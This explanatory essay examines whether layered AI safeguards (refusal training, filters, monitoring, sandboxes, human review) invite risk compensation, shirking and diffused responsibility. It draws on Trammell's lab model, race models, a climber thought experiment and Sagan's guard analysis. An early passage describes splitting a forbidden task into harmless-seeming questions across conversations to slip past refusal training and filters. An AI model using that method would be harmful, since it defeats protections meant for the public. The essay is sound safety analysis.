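# Risk compensation and false confidence from layered AI safeguards

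## What layered AI safeguards are and how they could backfire

Companies that build advanced AI models protect them with several safeguards at once, so that one can catch what another misses. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long used this approach, which they call defense in depth. Risk compensation is the idea, from research on road safety and other everyday dangers, that people who feel better protected may take more risk. Critics argue that layered AI safeguards have this effect, making developers more willing to release dangerous models and the people behind each safeguard less careful. They also argue that layering leaves it unclear who has to act when something goes wrong.

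### The usual layers

A safeguard layer is one measure among several meant to stop the same harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of researchers, covers dozens of measures, but seven kinds do most of the work around a leading model:

- Refusal training. Developers train the model itself to turn down harmful requests, partly by rewarding answers that human raters approve of and partly by rehearsing known attacks. New attacks keep working anyway; one crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful ones.
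- Input and output filters. Separate software screens what users send and what the model returns, and blocks what looks dangerous. Filters work well against accidents and ordinary misuse, but they cost extra computing power and some attacks get past them.
- Monitoring. Staff and automated tools look for signs of misuse or deception in conversations, in the model's written reasoning and sometimes in its internal computations.
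- Account enforcement. The company shuts down accounts that it finds engaging in crime.
- Restricted access. The company vets users, releases a model in stages, or offers it only through an online service that it controls.
- Isolated test environments, or sandboxes. An AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering questions) runs where it cannot, say, post to the internet or change files on the wider system.
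- Human review. A person approves or overrides the system's decisions. This is too slow for a chat service with millions of users, and reviewers tend to trust the system more than they should.

None of these safeguards is reliable alone, and their weaknesses differ. A user can split a forbidden task into questions that are each harmless by themselves and spread them over several conversations. Each question may pass both the refusal training and the filters. A monitor that covers the account's whole history is more likely to catch the pattern.

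Layering is appealing mostly because several weak safeguards can combine into a strong one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule: if the layers fail independently, an attacker's chance of getting past all of them is the product of their miss rates, $\prod_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is the miss rate of layer $i$. Three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A single layer would have to catch 99.9% of dangerous requests to match them, and nobody knows how to build that layer. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar comparison with more layers. One technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster, whereas ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave one chance in ten billion.

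In practice, failures often coincide. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If Dung and Mai's ten techniques always failed together, using all ten would protect no better than using one.

Engineers can try to measure that overlap and correct for it. But the calculation also treats as fixed how many dangerous requests arrive and how often each layer misses, and people's choices change both. A developer decides how capable a model to release, and to whom. Under the safety policies that several developers have published, that decision depends partly on the safeguards. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards, the developer is supposed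 to add them or hold the model back. Better safeguards can therefore allow developers to release a more dangerous model, which is how the policy is meant to work. Outsiders can't easily check whether the developer then accepts too much risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established mechanism for validating that judgment before release.

### How much of the gain changed behavior cancels

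The share of an expected safety gain that changed behavior cancels is the offset:

$$\text{offset} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual reduction in harm}}{\text{reduction expected if behavior stayed the same}}$$

At 0% the whole gain arrives. At 100% people have used all of it up, and above 100% the safeguard has made things worse. (The offset can also be negative, if a safeguard somehow makes people more careful.)

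In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 dangerous requests and has one safeguard layer that misses 10% of them, so 100 get through. The developer adds two more layers, equally good and independent of the first. If nobody changes their behavior, 1 request should now get through, a reduction of 99. But suppose the developer, confident in the three layers, releases the model more widely, and dangerous requests rise to 10,000. The teams behind the layers also become less careful, and each layer's miss rate rises to 20%. Then 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 80 requests get through. The reduction is 20 instead of 99, so the changes in behavior offset 1 − 20/99, or about 80%, of the expected reduction.

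| Case | Dangerous requests | Miss rate per layer | Requests that get through | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | n/a |
| Three layers, same behavior | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 0% |
| Three layers, more requests | 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 9% |
| Three layers, laxer upkeep | 1,000 | 20% | 8 | 7% |
| Three layers, both changes | 10,000 | 20% | 80 | 80% |

Either change alone does little damage, but together, ten times the requests and eight times the joint miss rate produce eighty times the harm the developer expected. A small further change then erases the safeguards' remaining benefit. If the miss rate rises to about 21.5% per layer, 100 requests get through again. Total harm is the same if the miss rate stays at 20% but the developer has moved to a more capable model and each successful misuse does a quarter more harm.

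The safeguards in the last row cut the success rate of dangerous requests from 10% to 0.8%, but total harm has fallen by only a fifth. A developer could publish the per-request figure in good faith and still mislead readers about how much danger remains. The offset, however, leaves out benefits, and the wider release that brought in more dangerous requests presumably brought in many useful ones too.

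Anyone who estimates an offset also has to calculate the expected reduction correctly. Suppose the three layers share some weaknesses, so that 20 of the original 1,000 requests get through even though nobody has changed their behavior. An analyst who assumed the layers fail independently would compute an offset of 19% and attribute it to complacency, when the cause was an engineering mistake.

### Who changes behavior, and what they have to believe

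Several mechanisms could offset the benefits of AI safeguards, and arguments about safeguards often fail to distinguish them. These mechanisms involve different people and beliefs, so evidence for one may be weak evidence for another.

Risk compensation occurs when the person deciding how to use a protected system takes more risk because they believe its safeguards have lowered the danger. A driver might choose a higher speed, or a developer might release a more powerful model. Their belief can be accurate. Economists call this the Peltzman effect when the protection comes from safety regulation, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules. Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis adds that people hold to a target level of risk, so their extra risk-taking tends to offset the entire safety gain unless that target changes. Trammell's *notes on risk compensation*, an essay that applies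 the idea to an AI company, distinguishes it from the crowding out of safety work. If outside researchers make models safer, the company might respond by releasing a more capable model, which is risk compensation, or by cutting its own safety work, which is crowding out. It could also do both.

Social shirking happens when people put less effort into checking because they know others are also checking and believe, as Ghaffarzadegan puts it in *How a System Backfires*, that others will take up the job. Only people can shirk, so adding a second filter doesn't make the first one less careful, but it might make the engineers who tune and test the first one less careful. Checking can also get worse without shirking. Bunn, in *thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a comment on security at nuclear sites, observes that a site that adds guards in a hurry may end up with tired or poorly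 vetted ones. Those guards may be trying as hard as ever. An AI company that spreads the same safety staff over more layers could have similar problems.

Diffused responsibility occurs when several parties could prevent a harm and each expects another to do so. The idea comes from research on bystanders. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* summarizes Darley and Latané's 1968 work as finding that people are less likely to help when others could also help. Ghaffarzadegan treats shirking as a form of diffused responsibility, but a checker who shirks has a task and does it badly, while under diffused responsibility the task may belong to nobody. In AI, this could most obviously happen between the provider, which builds the model, and the deployer, which puts it into an application that people use. The provider may expect the deployer to screen users, and the deployer may expect the model to refuse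 dangerous requests, even if each does its own work conscientiously. A related problem is pluralistic ignorance, in which people take the calm of those around them as a sign that nothing is wrong. For example, three teams could notice the same odd pattern in a model's logs and each do nothing because the others seem unconcerned.

Safety theater refers to measures that increase people's sense of safety more than they reduce the danger. The term adapts "security theater", which *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines as security designed mainly to make people feel more secure. Schneier's example was a hospital that put radio tags on newborns' ankles to prevent abductions. The United States had seen about 233 such abductions in 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births. He mostly approved of the tags, because new parents were more frightened than the facts warranted and the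 tags brought their feelings closer to the truth. Security theater does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are. With AI, users might paste in private documents, or officials might drop a line of questioning, because they believe a safeguard works better than it does. Unlike ordinary risk compensation, this effect requires a mistaken belief, which accurate information about the safeguard should in principle correct.

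Moral hazard, which is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss, would persist even with accurate information. The person taking the risk collects the gains and may well be right that the losses will fall on others. An AI company that earns the revenue from a release while strangers suffer most of the damage from misuse has this incentive whether or not it overrates its filters. Safeguards can strengthen the incentive if the company expects them to protect it in court. Schneier noticed that the ankle tags, too, put a hospital in a better position when a grieving mother sues.

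Moral licensing does not require any belief about danger. *Moral self-licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) reviews evidence that past good deeds free people to do things they would otherwise avoid for fear of feeling or appearing immoral. The good deed may offset the bad one, or it may change how the bad one looks. In an AI company, an executive might approve a doubtful release after a year of heavy spending on safety, believing something like "we are the responsible ones", even if the spending did not address the dangers of that particular release. Effron, in another review, calls the effect reliable but modest, and reports that people can also feel licensed by good deeds they only plan to do, or by those of other members of their group. If that carries over to companies, one team could feel licensed by another team's safety work.

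### Four views

One worry about layered safeguards is that people use safer systems more dangerously. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this idea to AI by analogy with seatbelts. *AI Safety* (2024) gives a more pessimistic version, using the example of a rock climber who will eventually fall. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher first, which makes the fall worse. This version requires the fall to be certain, which is a strong assumption to make about AI.

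Others hold that adding checks weakens each one. This argument goes back to Sagan, who warned in his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make nuclear facilities less secure. A third camp says that AI guardrails reassure more than they protect. Its members care less about what developers do than about what the public and its representatives stop demanding.

The opposing view is that layering is worth it despite changes in behavior. Its defenders can accept substantial risk compensation, since even the 80% offset in the invented case left less harm than before. They can also point out that people adjust to danger as well as to safety. Carlsmith (2022) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect to see people not flying, rather than constant crashes.

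Much of the disagreement is about how much of a safety gain people offset by taking more risk, and whether a second checker makes the first less careful and, if so, by enough to cancel the benefit of having two. There is also disagreement about whether visible safety work leads whole organizations to take more risk, or only individuals. Other questions concern the AI industry's record: whether developers have used layered safeguards to justify releasing more capable models, whether trust in one safeguard led them to neglect others, and who is responsible when providers and deployers each rely on the other.

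## The view that safer systems are used more dangerously

In a survey of injury research, Hedlund describes people who "use up" added safety through riskier actions. Giving up part of a safety gain for something else you want, such as a quicker drive home, is often sensible, which makes the theory hard to dismiss. Its two best-known versions disagree about how much of the gain people give up.

### Two theories of the driver

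Wilde argued that changes in behavior cancel the entire benefit of a safety measure. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people compare the risk they perceive with the level they are willing to accept, and adjust their behavior until the two match. A thermostat works similarly. Insulating a house lets the boiler run less, but the rooms stay at the temperature set on the dial.

Suppose a driver's accident risk is $hx$, where $x$ is the amount of risky driving he does and $h$ is the danger of each unit of it. If he aims for a risk of $R$, he chooses $x = R/h$, which offsets 100% of any reduction in $h$. For example, if better brakes halve $h$, he doubles $x$ and his risk returns to $R$.

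This result holds only if the driver judges the improvement in his brakes correctly and his target level of risk stays the same. If he doesn't know about the improvement, he leaves $x$ unchanged and gets the whole benefit, but he ends up worse off than before if he overrates it. Wilde thought the target depended on what people expect to gain and lose by taking risks, so he favored rewards for accident-free driving.

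Peltzman's driver trades speed against safety and has no target level of risk. He speeds up until the expected harm from going a little faster equals the value of the time he would save. Let $B(x)$ be his benefit from an amount $x$ of risky driving, $h$ the crash probability that each unit of $x$ adds, and $D$ his loss in a crash. He chooses the $x$ at which $B'(x) = hD$. Better brakes lower $h$, which reduces the expected harm from each unit of risky driving, so he does more of it.

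How much more riskily the driver drives depends on how quickly the benefits level off. If $h$ halves and he multiplies his risky driving by $m$, his accident risk becomes $m/2$ times what it was, and the offset is $m - 1$. If his benefit is $-1/x$, which levels off fast, he increases $x$ by 41% and loses 41% of the safety gain. If it is $\log x$, he doubles $x$ and loses the whole gain. If it is $\sqrt{x}$, he quadruples $x$ and his accident risk doubles, which is an offset of 300%.

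Wilde predicts a full offset, which Peltzman's theory also allows, and a driver could reach it without having a target level of risk. Wilde's theory is therefore bolder and much easier to refute. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams flatly reject his claim that road safety research had validated it. Almost no measurement could refute Peltzman's theory, because it allows any offset until someone specifies how much the driver values speed.

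### Trammell's model of an AI lab

The economist Philip Trammell applies Peltzman's reasoning to an AI lab deciding how capable a model to release. Others have already done an amount of safety work $S$. The lab then chooses a level of capability $C$, which also covers how widely it deploys the model. It does no safety work of its own, so it cannot respond to $S$ by reducing that work.

Trammell sets the lab's payoff at zero if the release causes an existential catastrophe and at $C + k$ if it doesn't, where $C$ is the model's capability. The constant $k$ is how much the people at the lab prefer life without advanced AI to the catastrophe. He measures capability by its value to the lab, so each unit of $C$ adds one unit to the payoff from survival. $C = 0$ is the most capable model that carries no risk, so a lab that chooses it may still be selling something useful.

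More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it. A simple function that behaves this way is $e^{-C/S}$, so the lab maximizes

$$(C + k)\,e^{-C/S}.$$

Raising $C$ slightly increases the prize by a proportion $1/(C+k)$ and lowers the chance of collecting it by a proportion $1/S$. The lab stops where these are equal, at $C = S - k$, provided that $S$ is greater than $k$. Substituting this into the survival function gives

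$$P(\text{survival}) = e^{k/S - 1}.$$

If $S$ is less than $k$, any risky release is a bad bet, so the lab chooses $C = 0$ and survival is certain.

When $k$ is positive, the formula gives lower survival as $S$ rises. With $k = 1$, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise survival from 0.61 to 0.78 if the lab kept capability at 1. But the lab raises capability to 3, so survival drops to 0.47.

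| How the lab ranks life without AI | Capability as S goes from 2 to 4 | Survival at S = 2 | Survival at S = 4, capability unchanged | Survival at S = 4, lab responds | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than catastrophe (k = 1) | 1 to 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 178% |
| Equally bad (k = 0) | 2 to 4 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 100% |
| Worse than catastrophe (k = −1) | 3 to 5 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 75% |

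When $k$ is zero, the chance of survival is $1/e$, or about 37%, no matter how much safety work anyone does. The lab behaves as if it had one of Wilde's target levels of risk. Safety work raises the chance of survival only when $k$ is negative, which means the people at the lab would rather risk extinction than go without AI.

Safety work backfires with the most cautious of these labs because that lab had been holding back, and so had caution to give up. The lab in the bottom row had little to give up because it was already close to reckless, with a survival chance of 22%.

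Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. A government that wants people to eat more carrots can pay for better carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper. The shopper will probably buy more carrots, but she may buy either more or fewer potatoes. The lab's two goods are capability and survival. Doubling $S$ lets it have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, which is like halving the price of capability. Safety work in this model therefore subsidizes capability, and a lab with positive $k$ responds by choosing so much more capability that its chance of survival falls.

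This result depends on capability and safety work entering the survival function only as the ratio $C/S$, not on the curve being exponential. A reader of Trammell's essay objected that some useful AI surely carries no risk, so the curve should start out flat. The function $1 - (C/S)^2$ starts out flat, and with $k = 0$ it gives a survival chance of two thirds, again regardless of $S$.

The lab does not have to be mistaken about anything, either. Trammell also considers a lab with false confidence, which believes twice as much safety work has been done as really has. It chooses $C = 2S - k$, and with $k = 1$ and $S = 2$ survival is only 0.22, against 0.61 for a lab that judges correctly. Doubling $S$ still lowers survival, to 0.17, and would still raise survival if $k$ were negative. Correcting the lab's beliefs would make its release much safer, but the lab would still compensate.

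### Why aircraft got safer anyway

In the model so far, the benefits of capability never run out. Trammell regards this as its least realistic assumption. Suppose instead that the lab has no use for capability above 3, perhaps because customers would not pay for it. With $k = 1$, survival falls from certainty to 0.47 as safety work rises from 1 to 4, just as before. Beyond that point the lab has nothing left to buy with its safety gains. Survival climbs back to 0.78 when $S$ reaches 12 and to 0.90 when it reaches 30. Plotted against safety work, survival is U-shaped. (The turn would be smoother in reality, with a little compensation at every level.)

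Trammell uses aircraft as an example. Nobody would board planes that crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so making planes safer led people to fly and caused crashes that would not otherwise have happened. Further safety work then greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. Airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly as planes became safer, because passengers would get only perhaps a slightly cheaper ticket and save a few minutes on the safety video.

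Stock-car racing is different, because driving just a little faster can noticeably improve a driver's chance of winning. Trammell expects more compensation there than on ordinary roads. He makes a similar guess about heroin. It currently kills fewer people than alcohol, but far fewer people use it, largely because of the danger. If someone made it exactly as safe as alcohol, so many more people might take it that deaths would eventually rise. (The aircraft and heroin examples count total deaths, while the model tracks the risk of one release.)

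Trammell says he doesn't know whether the effect is large for AI. In his model, extra risk-taking can more than cancel out a safety improvement only if the lab prefers no release to a catastrophe, and fear of catastrophe is keeping it well below the capability it would otherwise choose. Another reader doubted the second condition, suggesting that developers might go at full speed until they either succeed or fail. A lab already going as fast as it can won't respond to safety work by speeding up, so the work reduces risk as intended. Trammell mostly agreed about the labs of the time, but thought this could well change once AI systems offered much larger rewards along with much larger dangers.

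He also points out that compensation takes time. New safety work lowers risk until the lab has built something more capable, so a researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a paper has learned little. Some work called safety research isn't $S$. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities may show the lab that it has been too optimistic, which tends to lower $C$. A legal cap on $C$ would end the compensation, and further safety work would then reduce risk by its full amount.

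### The dangerous valley

In the top row of the table, the extra safety work raises the lab's expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89 even though survival falls, because the lab considers the added capability worth the risk. If everyone else valued capability and survival as the lab does, they would have no complaint, and the 178% offset would simply reflect a free choice about how to use the safety improvement. Proponents of the view therefore need a reason to think that the lab's choice is bad for other people.

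Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, give an argument based on moral hazard, since a developer bears only part of the damage from releasing a system. Even a selfish developer holds back a very unsafe system, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. Releasing a very safe system is fine for everybody. They call the range in between a dangerous valley, where a system is safe enough for the developer to gain from releasing it but too unsafe for society to gain. A safety improvement that moves a system into the valley but not past it leaves society worse off.

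Trammell's formulas show how wide such a valley could be. Keep the lab's $k$ at 1, but suppose that the rest of society puts the value of life without advanced AI at 10. The lab releases a risky model as soon as $S$ passes 1. At $S = 2$, society's expected payoff is $(1 + 10) \times 0.61$, or about 6.7, compared with the 10 it would have had without the release. It doesn't get back to 10 until $S$ reaches about 17. (Survival is only 39% even there, and what makes the gamble worthwhile is the model's unlimited supply of benefits, which is one more reason not to take the width literally.)

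Guest and colleagues assume that a developer has a reasonably accurate idea of the risk, though a developer could also enter the valley by mistake. They see the same problem when regulators approve a release, and in decisions to start or continue training a model that could be dangerous even before release. To influence the decision to release, they suggest that a government could require licenses, or that developers could promise to share out very large profits, which would reduce their incentive to gamble. They expect public support for alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend) to be highly beneficial if measures like these are in place. They regard the valley as a reason to control releases alongside safety research, and do not suggest doing less of that research.

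### Rival developers

A developer with no rivals always gains from safety work, by its own standards, but competing developers can all lose from it. For example, two developers might compete for a prize worth 1, each choosing between a cautious model and a powerful one. Cautious models are harmless, and if both developers choose them, each has an even chance of winning. A powerful model beats a cautious one but has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, in which case both developers lose 1 and neither wins the prize.

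If the first developer expects the second to be cautious, it should be cautious too, because caution is worth 0.5 to it and the powerful model is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. Now suppose that researchers make powerful models safer and the chance of disaster falls from 30% to 20%. The powerful model is now worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, which is more than caution is worth. The second developer makes the same calculation, and both release powerful models. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, up from zero. Each developer's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to slightly below zero.

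Once both developers are racing, further safety improvement only reduces the danger. Cutting each model's risk from 20% to 10% lowers the joint risk from 36% to 19%. As with Trammell's lab, safety work does harm when it leads a developer to stop holding back.

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and several colleagues have studied such races in much more detail, mostly between states competing over military technology, including AI. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if rivals are not yet using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse efforts to make those technologies safer. They also find that a state that has fallen behind may avoid a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is moderate or the state has little chance of winning. A more capable laggard facing a bitter enemy is more dangerous because it will cut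 corners on safety.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes a big difference to who wins. This resembles Trammell's point about stock cars. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Emery-Xu, Trager and Mckay Jensen, shows that subsidizing computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it.

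*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little behavioral evidence for the laggard's temptation. People who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often, and players also reacted to their opponents' earlier choices. This supports the models' account of rivalry, but the experiment doesn't measure an offset. That would require making the unsafe option less dangerous and seeing how many more people chose it.

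Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares more safety research with slower development in a model of three companies racing from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms top human experts in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario and does not present as an estimate. The companies start with 5% of their computing power going to safety research. Requiring all three to raise this share to 25% lowers the modeled risk to 53.6%, while a common limit on development speed lowers it to 4.1%.

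In Gan's model, extra safety effort still reduces risk, but by far less than slowing down would. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but does not address speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster. Gan also summarizes work by Fudenberg and Koh, who model two firms facing a shared risk of disaster. In their model, the firms can race forever if the risk is low, but a high risk rules out racing. This is the same tipping point as in the two-developer example, approached from the opposite direction.

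Some safety researchers accept that their own work could have this effect. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a method for reading and steering what goes on inside an AI model, ends with a checklist of possible side effects. One is that the method may make people worry less about deceptive AI, which may lead developers or countries to race harder.

### The doomed rock climber

Every argument so far depends on somebody choosing to take more risk. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, do without that. The chalk that takes their doomed climber higher works exactly as it should, and nobody becomes careless. The argument about AI has four premises:

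1. Certain Failure. A safety failure will occur, by which they mean something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting Worse. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common Decency. If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

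It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but almost nobody will accept its conclusion, and they ask readers which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions from the argument. Sterilizing a scalpel doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels, and although checklists may have helped make larger aircraft possible, the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh the harm from occasional crashes.

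The Comparison premise is fairly plausible for AI, whose power has been growing and where a disaster would probably interrupt that growth. Some safety work even speeds up the growth. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that safety research, such as work on making models more truthful, can also make them more capable. Guest and colleagues add that a more reliable product earns money, which its developer can spend on training the next model.

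*AI Safety* considers three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Pointing out that safety measures make disasters rarer doesn't answer the argument, because it objects to the longer wait for the first disaster that results. Mitigators accept that failure will come and try to soften it, as a net would for the climber. Holists say the argument is wrong to focus on the first failure. We might learn from it, or AI might do enough good beforehand to justify it, or a terrible outcome might be coming anyway, in which case we may as well prevent the smaller disasters on the way.

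The three philosophers raise three difficulties, first against optimism and then against the other replies. The first is bottlenecking. Every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people or equipment, such as the programmer who writes it or the switch that cuts the power, and there is a limit to how reliable these can be. The second is the perfection barrier. Each step toward perfect safety is harder than the last because it requires more precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage without any. They call the third equilibrium fluctuation. Even if powerful AI helps people defend against it as much as it threatens them, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad fluctuation is enough to cause a disaster. The later it happens, the more powerful the system will be.

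Mitigation faces these difficulties too, and repairing damage is often harder than preventing it. Mitigation may also make the timing of failures more variable, and if damage grows steeply, the later failures add more harm than the earlier ones avoid. On learning from failure, they reply that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. They consider it a dangerous gamble to hope that AI's benefits will outweigh a final catastrophe. They concede more to the holist who thinks a terrible outcome is coming anyway, agreeing that such cases are complicated. But they add that AI that seems safe may attract more funding and so bring the final disaster closer, and this argument does involve risk compensation.

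The argument depends mostly on Certain Failure, a premise that rules out the usual benefit of a safety measure, which is that the accident may never happen. Suppose the climber has the same chance of falling at each numbered ledge, and a fall from ledge $n$ does $n$ units of damage. The table gives the expected damage from her first fall, counting zero if she reaches the top.

| Chance of falling at each ledge | Endless climb | 20 ledges | 10 ledges |
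|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 20 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

If the climb is endless, the climber is certain to fall, and the philosophers are right that every improvement in her grip makes things worse. If the climb has ten ledges, every improvement makes things better. With twenty ledges, a little chalk makes things worse but a lot makes them better, so the climber also has a dangerous valley.

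The rejoinders support the claim that no AI safeguard will ever be perfect, which is weaker than the claim they are meant to establish, that we are on the endless climb. Imperfect safeguards don't make failure certain. If the climber's chance of falling starts at 10% and halves at each ledge, she is never perfectly safe, but her chance of ever falling is only about 19%, even if the climb goes on forever. The perfection barrier is a reason to doubt that AI safeguards could improve that quickly. Even if they did, expected harm would grow without limit if the damage from a fall doubled at each ledge.

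Whether safeguards reduce overall risk also depends on how fast developers choose to advance AI capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Carlsmith in which a developer stays safe as long as the capability it can handle safely exceeds the capability it has reached. AI systems can help with safety research, but if developers replace each generation twice as quickly, they have half as long to use it for that. A developer that slows down improves its odds of staying safe. If it stops at a fixed level of capability, safeguards reduce its risk without leading it to build more dangerous systems.

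Getting Worse also assumes that the first fall determines how badly things go. That makes sense if an early disaster frightens people into stopping. But if the climber continues upward from the same ledge after each fall, what matters is the total damage from all her falls. Over twenty ledges, the expected total is 42 units when her chance of falling at each is 20%, and 21 units when it is 10%. In this case, chalk that halves her chance of falling also halves the expected harm, however long the climb. To recommend withholding safeguards from AI, one would have to believe both that a large failure is coming regardless and that having it early would stop or moderate what comes next. The philosophers call it somewhat naive to hope that a worse failure would at least end all climbing, though they admit that they have no decisive argument against that hope. It seems no safer to hope that a mild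 failure would end it.

They also concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock make it easier to climb, and the climber can grab them on the way down. They write that climbing with handles could be a great idea, even though she will be higher when she falls. Many of the layers around an AI model are more like handles than chalk. Refusal training mostly prevents misuse, but an isolated test environment limits the damage an AI agent can do after it has gone wrong, and closing a criminal's account cuts short misuse already under way.

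## The view that extra checks weaken each check

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that guards can make other guards less effective. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to station more guards at American nuclear sites. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warns that this simple and tempting response could leave the sites less secure. After a disaster, officials want people to see them act, even when nobody is sure of the cause, and hiring guards is a visible way to do so.

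Sagan's reasons are shared failures, social shirking and overcompensation. In a shared failure, an added part disables all the others. For example, one engine can catch fire and destroy a plane whose other engines work, or a new guard can turn out to be helping the attackers. Social shirking and overcompensation (his name for risk compensation) happen because people know they have backups.

### Six guards and no security

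Engineers developed the theory of redundancy for machines, and a pump works equally well with or without a backup. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints passages in which Sagan points out that people and agencies know they have backups, and so may shirk. He thinks the technical literature on safety rarely considers this.

His model of shirking starts with one guard who has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. Each added guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness, so each member of a force of $n$ guards has effectiveness $e = 0.75 - 0.15(n-1)$. If any one guard can stop the attack and the guards fail independently, the force stops it with probability

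$$1 - (1 - e)^n.$$

Adding a second guard improves security even though each guard is then only 60% effective. Both guards fail together 16% of the time, whereas one guard alone fails 25% of the time, so the force is 84% effective. The force's effectiveness falls slightly to 83% with a third guard, then to 76% with a fourth and 56% with a fifth. With six guards, individual and overall effectiveness are both zero.

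Without shirking, two guards would have been 94% effective, so shirking offsets about half the expected gain. It offsets 96% of the gain with four guards and 178% with five.

A second checker reduces overall protection only if the shirking is severe. In Sagan's example, each guard's effectiveness would have to fall from 75% to below 50% before two guards did worse than one. More generally, if a lone checker misses a share $m$ of problems, $n$ independent checkers do worse only when each misses a share greater than $m^{1/n}$. For example, if one reviewer misses 10% of problems and adding a second makes each miss 30%, the pair still catches 91%, compared with 90% for the lone reviewer. That small gain might not justify the cost of the second reviewer.

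### Bunn's reply

Sagan assumed the 15 points rather than measuring them. Bunn, replying in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*, showed how much the result depends on that assumption. He first multiplied instead of subtracting, so that each added guard leaves the others with 85% of their previous effectiveness, and then tried 95%. His last model assumed that a lone guard is 10% effective, and that each guard's effectiveness grows by 20% with every guard added up to ten and shrinks by 5% with every one after that.

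| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Grow, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With the 0.85 multiplier, security peaks near 92% and then declines gently. Bunn writes that it never collapses, which is true for the forces he plots, of up to fifteen guards. But if the same rule held for twenty guards, the force would be only 50% effective, which is worse than one guard. With the 0.95 multiplier, the decline comes much later, and a force of fifty is still about 96% effective. So adding guards eventually reduces security in the multiplicative models too, and the practical question is how close a real force is to that point.

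Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, which suggests that experienced people don't expect effectiveness to fall to zero once there are a handful of guards. This is fairly weak evidence because it reflects only what those people believe, and Sagan argues that such people overlook shirking.

His reason for the last column is better. Guards at some American plants had told the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that they would probably run because terrorists would hopelessly outgun them, and that they expected their colleagues to run too. If the force were large enough to win, more of them would presumably stay and fight, so awareness of the other guards would make each guard more effective.

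Larger guard forces can also police themselves by adopting a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. If three attackers strike a site, one traitor among five guards could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably would not be.

Bunn also questions what "75% effective" means. A force that reliably defeats three attackers may be useless against ten. Nuclear regulators therefore specify a design basis threat, the number and capabilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. A single percentage doesn't show that an extra guard may add almost nothing against a small threat but a great deal against a larger one.

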